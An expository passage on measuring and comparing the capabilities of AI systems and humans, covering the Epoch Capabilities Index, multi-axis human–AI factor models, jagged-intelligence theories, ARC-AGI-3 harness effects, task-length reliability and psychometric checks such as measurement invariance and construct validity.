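Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, α(*C* − *D*) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97. Since σ(0.97) is 0.72, the model should score 72 percent. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59 percent on it. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to raise its ARC-AGI score from 20 to 80 percent, and about 35 points to do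 the same on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, looking for values that make the expected scores match the real ones. If an old model and a new one were never tested on the same benchmark, they can still be placed on one scale through a model from the years between that shares a benchmark with each. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two.

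Because the equation has only one number for each model, the index always ranks models in a single order, even if their abilities don't form one. It can't represent one model being better at coding and another at mathematics. Two models with the same capability have the same expected score on every benchmark, and Claudiness counts as error. This error is usually modest. The median correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, although Epoch AI reports one as low as 0.46. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

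### An order without distances

Epoch AI holds that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the index, which would make it an interval scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark data can be used to rank models but not to measure the distances between them.

The distances depend on the choice of curve. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, going from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark is roughly the same gain in capability as going from 73 to 88 or from 88 to 95. On a straight line, the first gain would be more than three times as large as the last. Researchers can't tell from the data which curve is right. Lewis points to a comparison in which the S-shaped curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation in scores and a straight line with flat ends explained 86.8 percent.

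Lewis considers this a relatively minor problem, because most reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture. Even replacing the models' index values with their ranks changes little, since the two correlate at about 0.97. The bigger problem is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new benchmarks to separate the best current models, so different benchmarks measure the top and bottom of the scale. To put them on one scale with meaningful distances, Epoch AI has to assume that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scale would show only the order of the models.

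The index shows AI progress speeding up in mid-2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out then too, and benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Lewis suspects that some of the apparent acceleration comes from testing reasoning models on the tasks that suit them best, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. Recalculating the index for each model using only benchmarks older than the model would be a useful check.

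A scale with natural units doesn't solve the problem either. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. This is a ratio scale, but if capability were proportional to time horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would mean a time horizon about 16 times as long, so progress that looks steady on the index looks explosive when measured by time horizon.

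In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) had already argued that most benchmark scores lack natural units, but was less concerned about time horizons because they estimate something in the real world. Both views are reasonable, since a time horizon can be a good measure of the length of task a model can complete even if it doesn't measure intelligence.

Most replies to Lewis accept the main argument. One commenter on Lewis's post writes that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with it. Another points out that temperature is less straightforward than it seems, because different kinds of thermometer disagree between the points where they have been set to match. Scientists still found temperature useful, and an imperfect index of AI capability can be useful if it predicts things people care about. This is a good defence of using the index, but it doesn't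 make the distances on it meaningful. Lewis hopes that theory might one day do for AI what thermodynamics did for temperature.

Lewis's criticism undermines claims that one model is twice as intelligent as another or that intelligence is growing exponentially, but not the order of the models. That order is still uncertain for models close together on the index, because adding more coding benchmarks, for example, would favour the models that are best at coding.

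### Where humans would fall

Like *g* among people, a factor among AI models describes only differences within the group, so it does not by itself show where humans would fall. Suppose that three models take two benchmarks and score 20 on both, 50 on both and 80 on both. The correlation is perfect, and a single number gives both of a model's scores. A person who scores 95 on one benchmark and 30 on the other cannot be ranked on this scale, because they do better than all three models on the first benchmark and worse than two of them on the second. Nobody could have predicted this from the correlation among the models, even with a thousand more models that fit the same pattern.

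Lewis expects a single dimension to fit people's scores on AI benchmarks, or AI models' scores on IQ tests, less well than it fits each group's scores on its own tests. A single dimension works for people because human brains are much alike, and one works for language models for the same reason, but the two dimensions are rather different. Lewis suggests that a bat scientist might describe humans as having astonishing vision and terrible sonar.

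## Humans and AI systems compared on the same tasks

To see where humans fall among AI models, researchers need both to take the same tests. Many AI benchmarks include a human score, but it often comes from only a few people, and different groups took different benchmarks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected these scores and tried to combine people and AI models in a single statistical analysis.

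### Nine groups of people among the models

The lab started from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability score, and treated groups of people as extra test-takers. The nine groups range from average humans to committees of domain experts, and two consist of high-school students.

A single score for each person or model didn't work for all the benchmarks, because people lead on visual puzzles while many models lead on science questions. In the lab's data, ordinary people get almost everything right on VPCT, a visual reasoning test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, highly skilled people get 22 percent on questions outside their fields, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Many models do well on GPQA Diamond and badly on VPCT.

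When the lab fitted a single scale, it therefore left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including VPCT and ARC-AGI. This is the same as giving them a weight of zero, and much of the evidence for human superiority goes with them. In September 2026 the lab published a version that keeps these benchmarks and gives each test-taker four abilities. In outline, the expected score on a benchmark is

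score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the benchmark's loadings on them, *d* is its difficulty, *c* is the score a guesser would get and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Epoch index. The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, much as in process overlap theory, but the software did not converge on a solution.

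The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that load most purely on them:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | The best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above all nine groups of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists |
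| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense questions | Below people, but no recent model has taken the main tests |

When the lab predicted scores it had held back, using four axes was far more accurate than using one, by about 1,000 on a logarithmic measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 33. This is good evidence that a single scale can't describe both humans and current models, though not that these four axes are the right ones.

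Models score well above human experts on science tests. The best model scored 95 percent on GPQA Diamond and the experts 81 percent, and on a test of chemistry knowledge the figures were 81 and 43 percent. But every model since 2023 is above the human groups on the science axis, and few people would say that the 2023 models were better at science than scientists. The lab concludes that the axis reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

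The experts' lead on puzzles is just as doubtful. No domain expert in the lab's data took any of the three benchmarks that define the puzzle axis. The experts' position on it comes largely from an assumption that they are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and it isn't obvious that a chemist would be better at visual puzzles than an engineer. None of the human scores come from the three benchmarks that define the agentic axis, either.

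The lab needed such assumptions because it had few scores. Only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit so little data equally well, as with Gould's rotated factors, and repeated runs produced different axes. The lab therefore required its estimates to rank experts at least as high as generalists, and committees at least as high as their members, on every ability. It also favored estimates in which each new model in a family was better than the last.

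With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes, but four placed the people differently. In those four, the best models are still below the average human on puzzles but are about to pass every group of people on agentic tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The lab's forecasts, such as models reaching the experts' level on puzzles by spring 2027, depend on which placement is right.

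### A profile of ten abilities

Researchers can also start from a list of human abilities rather than from existing benchmarks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities and makes each worth 10 points. An AI earns the points on small tasks. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

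| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which includes recalling a story after a delay or continuing to follow a user's corrections over time. GPT-4 also scored zero on reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-5 scored somewhat higher two years later.

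GPT-5's total score depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage were worth 40 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 60 equally, its score would fall from 57 to 38. A score of 100 means the same thing under any weighting, because a model must reach the standard of a well-educated adult on every listed ability to get it. Models earn no extra points for exceeding that standard. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so proving a famous theorem wouldn't raise its score. The profile can therefore show where AI falls short of people, but not how far it exceeds them.

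### From the jagged frontier to late 2026

In a field experiment published in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. This unevenness gets its name from "jagged technological frontier", their term for the boundary between the two kinds of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans 2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the related term "jagged intelligence".

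Mathematics is now one of the areas where AI performs best. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported that month, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. In an earlier contest on FrontierMath problems, teams of strong mathematics students and experts together solved 35 percent in four and a half hours. The teams had different questions and little time, but it would be hard to argue that people still lead in mathematics.

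The same models could be weak at games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low on simple two-dimensional puzzle games after proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The games, from the third version of ARC-AGI, have no instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 100 percent for humans and 0.26 percent for the best AI.

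By November the gap had closed, at least in one version of the test set-up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles on which the average person gets about 60 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the ARC-AGI-3 score was obtained with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, software that keeps a model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes.

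The software used with a model can greatly affect its score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and up to 99.9 percent with an adapter. Even with step-by-step reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7 percent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol had no adapter. Some of what looked like a lack of intelligence was a lack of memory between moves, and people always have that memory.

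ARC Prize also counted moves. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than this median on 96 percent of levels. Leaving out the people who gave up probably makes the human figure look better than it should, so Astra was more efficient than the typical person, though the test didn't compare it with the best players. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models.

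People seemed to have a firmer lead in learning from experience. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a July experiment in which models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. The models could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted. Their scores stayed flat, far below that of an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes and rarely tried different decks, though the choice of deck can double the best possible score.

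Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best models now score above the median of 13 people who played under similar conditions, and occasionally match the best of them. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, a trick the best human player had also found. The researchers then banned the card.

Because a model can score high without learning, Epoch AI also compared runs of ten games with runs of two. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in the longer run, and other leading models gained two or three. In July the gain had been zero or negative. These models learn by writing notes and rereading them, without any change to the model itself. A long-term memory score of zero now seems too low for a system that includes its notes, but whether Hendrycks and colleagues would give it points depends on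 how strictly one reads "store".

AI systems remain weak at physical tasks. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in November 2026, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, a striking result for a model built mainly for text and code. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 12 percent success rate for robots on real household tasks, most of which an ordinary adult could do without thinking.

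### Task length and reliability

METR's time horizon compares models with people on tasks of different lengths. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models complete half of its new, harder tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

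A 50 percent success rate is a low standard. Models and people also differ in how quickly their success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) divides the task length at which a test-taker succeeds 80 percent of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. This ratio would be about 0.3 if the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work. It is about 0.2 for every leading model since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people.

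Suppose a person and a model both complete half of all 16-hour tasks. With these ratios, the model completes 80 percent of 3.2-hour tasks, while the person reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 40 minutes. If we draw a standard curve (a Weibull curve) through each pair of points, the person completes about 32 percent of 64-hour tasks and the model about 16 percent. So although they have the same time horizon, the model is more reliable on short tasks and the person is more reliable on long ones.

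Mineault and colleagues emphasise the second half of this comparison. The time horizon, meaning the task length at which the best model succeeds half the time, grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the ratio hardly changed. The researchers think people do better on long projects because people notice when something is going wrong and change course. In their example, several leading models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of working code for an app to practise chess endgames, then filled it with illegal positions. A novice programmer would have written worse code but would probably have checked that the app worked. Still, if the time horizon keeps doubling, models could overtake people on 64-hour tasks even if the shape of the curve stays the same.

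### Why abilities are uneven

Mineault and colleagues trace the unevenness to training data. Models learn mostly from what people write down, and people rarely write down how they noticed a mistake, changed their minds or guessed what a friend was feeling. Developers then tune their models to benchmarks that seldom cover these abilities. This explains the chess app rather well but the puzzle games less well, since keeping a model's reasoning between moves raised its score from the sixties to nearly 100 percent without any new training.

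Gans offers a mathematical model in which unevenness is what we should expect even from a system that learns as well as possible. Imagine all tasks laid out along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers between them. In a gap that runs from *u* to *v*, the expected squared error at task *x* is

(*x* − *u*)(*v* − *x*) / (*v* − *u*)

The AI's expected error is zero at the known points and largest midway between them, so the AI can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. Users also encounter the long gaps more often than an average over gaps would suggest. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres.

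If training doubles the number of known points, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge is safer but just as uneven, because the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones. Gans uses this to explain why users still encounter surprising failures while benchmark scores rise.

However, the model doesn't imply that people will keep a lead. If a person is as reliable as a bridge whose spans are all 3 metres, an AI with spans of 2 and 8 metres is better than the person on the short spans and worse on the long ones. The same is true when the AI's spans halve to 1 and 4 metres. When they halve again, to half a metre and 2 metres, the AI is better everywhere. A mind with uneven abilities can therefore outperform a more even one on every task if its weakest abilities are strong enough. Gans's model also assumes that known points fall at random, whereas developers can look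 for the gaps and fill them.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, focus on that choice. Each step of training changes a model in whatever direction most reduces its errors on the training task. They calculate how much of each step goes towards each ability, and these shares add up to 1. Abilities that matter little to the training task get small shares and improve slowly. If *G*ᵢ is the gain in ability *i* and *Ḡ* is the average gain over *m* abilities, they measure jaggedness as

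*J* = (1/*m*) Σ(*G*ᵢ − *Ḡ*)²

If three abilities gain 6, 3 and 1 points, *J* is about 4.2. Twice as much training with the same shares would raise the gains to 12, 6 and 2 and *J* to 16.9, even though the weakest ability's gain had doubled. So a rising *J* wouldn't mean that AI was falling further behind people at anything.

Shu and Wei prove that with a fixed amount of training, putting more into one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities help each other. Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds differ on whether abilities do help each other, and the proof doesn't show which world we are in. It also assumes a fixed total amount of training, which hasn't been the case in practice. Their more useful prediction is that a bigger model with the same narrow training will stay uneven, while training aimed at a neglected ability will raise it. Researchers could test this by measuring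 how much of the training goes to each ability, but Shu and Wei present no such experiment.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Margondai and colleagues reviewed the evidence in July 2026 and listed areas where humans still had a clear advantage, namely long projects, unfamiliar problems, knowing when one is wrong, learning from few examples, and physical action. Their example of an unfamiliar problem was ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI had scored under 5 percent when the test was released in 2025. That part of the list was out of date within the month, as GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 percent on 9 July 2026. Small systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24 percent, and Faisal gives the 2026 winner's score as 91.25 percent.

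AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.26 to 99.9 percent in a little over five months, and the models' learning curves in Earthborne Rangers stayed flat only until the autumn. Epoch AI has seen similarly rapid improvement in Slay the Spire, a card game that models could barely win a few months earlier. They now win over 90 percent of games at the easiest setting, but at most 20 percent at the hardest.

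These examples reflect a selection effect, because researchers design benchmarks around things AI can't do, and published weaknesses attract developers' attention. The gaps we hear about are therefore the ones most likely to close, and they may not be typical of unmeasured gaps. ARC Prize is working on a successor to ARC-AGI-3, which it describes as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and a definite goal. If it finds another kind of task that people do easily and AI can't do at all, that would be evidence that many gaps remain, although so far each gap has lasted less time than the one before.

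AI may have narrowed its gap with humans least in learning efficiency. By age 13, a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words, as Margondai and colleagues note, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The recent results at games show that a trained model can pick up new rules quickly, sometimes in fewer moves than a person, but not that it could have become so capable from a child's experience.

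### How close AI is to dominance

On self-contained questions with checkable answers, the best AI systems are close to dominating any individual person. Nobody knows as much law, chemistry and mathematics as they do, and they beat the average person by a wide margin on ARC-AGI's puzzles. But strict dominance means never doing worse on any task in the set, and GPT-6.2 still misses about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2, while a panel of ordinary people can solve practically every puzzle. Whether AI ranks above humans on these tasks therefore also depends on whether it is compared with one person or a group.

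Among tasks a person can do at a computer in a day or two, the best AI systems beat typical people on most of those researchers have measured, and often beat skilled people. They don't beat the best people on every task. The strongest Earthborne Rangers player has a perfect score, which models match only occasionally, and people may still be more dependable on projects that last for weeks.

Across everything an ordinary adult can do, including cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so neither ranks above the other. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only intellectual activities, so cooking might not count. But the machine must far surpass every human at all of those activities, so it fails the definition if the best person can still keep up with it at even one game.

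## Whether a test measures the same thing in different kinds of mind

A person and an AI system that both answer 80 percent of a test's questions correctly may not have the same ability. Psychologists have a similar worry when they compare groups of people, such as native speakers of a language and recent immigrants. They have standard ways to check whether a test relates to the ability it measures in the same way in every group, a condition they call measurement invariance.

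### Comparing groups of people

Suppose a mathematics question consists of a long story about train timetables, and second-language speakers get it right less often than native speakers. The question isn't necessarily unfair, because the groups might differ in how good they are at mathematics. To find out, psychologists compare pupils who did equally well on the rest of the test:

| Score on the other 20 questions | Native speakers who get it right | Second-language speakers who get it right |
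|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 15 | 80% | 64% |

In both rows, the odds of a right answer are 2.25 times as high for native speakers as for second-language speakers. So the question partly tests reading, and second-language speakers lose marks on it even when their mathematics is just as good.

For a whole test, psychologists can compare the statistical model behind the scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the score on question *i* as

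*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's ability, λᵢ is the question's loading, αᵢ is a starting level and εᵢ is error. Under full measurement invariance, people with the same ability have the same chance of any score whatever their group, so αᵢ, λᵢ and the spread of the errors must be the same in every group. If only the loadings match, an extra unit of ability adds the same number of points in both groups, but one group may still score higher than the other at the same ability.

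A test can pass the check on individual questions and still be unfair. Psychologists compare pupils who have similar scores on the other questions, so they would miss a handicap that affected every question equally.

### Comparing people with chatbots

Running these checks on AI would require a representative sample of AI systems, and it isn't clear what that would be. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, many of them variants of a few originals. It's also unclear whether one model counts as one test-taker, since it can answer in the style of many different people.

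*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the loadings on a personality questionnaire, which measure how strongly each answer is related to a trait, differ substantially between language models and people. The models' average scores can still look human. For example, a model that agrees with everything might give 4 out of 5 to both "is outgoing" and "is quiet". Because quietness indicates low extraversion, the second answer is scored as 2, and the model's average is 3, which would be unremarkable for a person.

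Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tried the check on two tests of ability, a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. The researchers compared people and chatbots with equal scores on the other questions, and found ten questions on each test that worked differently for the two groups. As a control, they repeated the analysis 50 times with random samples of people in place of the chatbots. This produced no false alarms on the entrance exam, and frequent ones on the chemistry test only for a few poor questions, including one of the ten identified earlier.

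Four of the ten chemistry questions favoured the chatbots, which were good at applying rules and avoided common misconceptions. On a question about the conservation of matter, the chatbots were right 98 percent of the time and the students 48 percent. The other six questions favoured the students, including some about diagrams of particles and one that depends on noticing the phrase "measured under the same conditions". On that one, 78 percent of students were right, compared with little more than a third of the chatbots' attempts.

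Overall, the chatbots got 76 percent right and the students 71 percent. Without the four questions that favour chatbots, the students would lead by 77 to just over 73. Without all ten, the chatbots would lead by 85 to 73.

Test makers often drop or rewrite questions that work differently for different groups, but that is a doubtful fix when the groups are people and chatbots. It makes sense to remove long stories from a mathematics test, because reading them isn't part of mathematics. But a chatbot that can't read diagrams is worse at chemistry, so removing diagrams from a chemistry test would hide a real weakness. Checking for questions that work differently can show where people and chatbots differ, but someone still has to decide which differences are part of the ability being tested.

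The sample also included only six chatbots, three older and three newer. The newer ones may have seen the questions in training.

### Scores that are too high

A model trained on the test questions, or on very similar ones, may score well without having the ability being tested. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends checking for this by altering the questions. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she describes an experiment she ran with Martha Lewis using puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" When they rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did substantially worse.

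In 2025, researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details to arithmetic problems had a similar effect, substantially lowering the scores of every model they tested. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a problem about picking kiwis, with the added remark that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Both experiments used models that are now old, so they are better evidence that the method works than of how today's AI performs.

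A test-taker can also find a shortcut. Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

Mitchell's group tested whether people and AI models were using shortcuts to solve a simpler version of the ARC puzzles by asking them to state the rule behind each solution. When people solved a puzzle, they gave the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models. The models' other rules were wrong or fitted the examples in a way the designer hadn't intended. This suggests that accuracy alone overstated how well the models grasped the concepts, although the rule a model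 states may not be the one it used.

*Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) advises researchers, among other things, to guard against their tendency to see human qualities in machines, run control experiments to rule out other explanations, and investigate how a system reaches its answers. Psychologists who study babies already work this way. In 2007 a group reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helpful scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants' preference switched too. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI research.

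### Scores that are too low

A mind can also know more than its score suggests. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does in a particular situation. For example, babies' poor motor control hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one with something under it.

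Firestone suggests giving machines human limitations, giving humans machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. One experiment tested people and image-recognition networks on small patches of photographs. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and wheel, but their accuracy collapsed if the patch got any smaller. The networks' accuracy declined gradually as the same patches shrank. The researchers concluded that human vision depends on indivisible features and machine vision doesn't. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing the networks instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply.

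Making a test fairer doesn't always remove the difference between people and machines. Nine networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone found nothing unfair about the test. Some researchers took such failures as evidence of a basic limit of networks without feedback, in which signals travel only forwards. But *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence that this kind of visual reasoning might not need feedback.

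Human scores can be too low as well. *H-ARC* (2024) warns that people's average score on ARC puzzles depends on their pay, the time pressure and who takes part. Its own figures come from paid internet workers, who may not have tried their hardest. People also get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, while a program can repeat a task indefinitely. If only one side gets practice or clear instructions, the scores aren't comparable either. The questions can also be presented differently. People see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, whereas the models in Mitchell's experiment received rows of numbers representing colours.

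In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics often compare AI with an idealised picture of human thinking, a bias Buckner calls anthropofabulation. Psychologists have made a similar mistake when comparing children with chimpanzees. They tested the children on a familiar adult's lap, but tested the chimpanzees with strangers on the other side of a plastic screen.

Buckner also disputes the common view that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain may then replay these views during sleep, so Buckner would count tens of thousands of examples in all. Buckner is right that the toy should count as more than one example, but consecutive views are so alike that they probably teach less than the same number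 of different toys would.

The distinction between performance and competence can excuse too many failures, because a mind's defenders can always blame the test conditions. Macphail's hypothesis about animals has the same weakness. It also isn't always clear what counts as a test condition. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves. We could say that the model had the ability all along, or that remembering one's reasoning is part of the ability. Buckner warns that disputes like this can look empirical when people are interested in different abilities.

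### Construct validity

Mitchell, quoted in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, points out that beating humans on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Kearns, in an Oxford thesis on the subject, notes that users care whether a model can do the mathematics in their tax returns, not how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark.

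Kearns's statistical model separates an AI model's size from its abilities. It assumes that size influences abilities and that abilities influence benchmark scores, which also contain some measurement error. A rival method from computer science, which adapts the laws relating size to performance, leaves out measurement error and so fits the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns's model predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than the rival method did.

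Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability. This works if their flaws are unrelated, but if most of them share a flaw, such as questions that have leaked into training data, adding more benchmarks won't help. As it stands, the method also can't place people on the same scale, because it starts from a parameter count, which people don't have.

### The General Scales method

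Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start by rating the questions instead of the test-takers. They use 18 scales for abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and for knowledge of different fields. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In one example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. One scale measures the amount of work, because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but doesn't require better arithmetic.

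A language model used written guides to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked how well its ratings agreed with people's. They estimate a system's ability on a scale from how its success rate falls as that demand rises, controlling for other demands. The ability is roughly the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time. Unlike *g* or the Epoch index, this measure doesn't depend on which other systems took the test.

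Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing a question that requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's levels add up to 9 and the question's demands add up to 5, but the system should fail because it has only 2 of the second ability and needs 4.

The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, tested 15 language models and trained a program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether each model would answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 82 percent of the time on average for new questions from familiar tasks, and 80 percent for unfamiliar tasks. Guessing would give 50 percent. The program also predicted better than programs that worked from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

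The team then compared what 14 benchmarks measured with what their designers claimed they measured. The two did not overlap for nine of the benchmarks, including the SAT. The standard is strict, since a benchmark counts as measuring a scale only if it has enough questions at each level.

The method depends less on human categories than some alternatives do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, for example, propose describing AI in relation to human cognitive abilities. Zhou and colleagues also drew on research into animals and AI, and left out categories such as working memory and processing speed, which they thought revealed little about machines. But people still chose the scales and wrote the levels, and the ADeLe Team describes volume as the time a task could take a human.

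The ADeLe Team replies that the initial list of abilities matters little if researchers then test how well it predicts performance. This is a good defence of the method as a way of predicting what AI can do. But if quite different lists predict equally well, a list's success doesn't show that minds really divide into the abilities on it.

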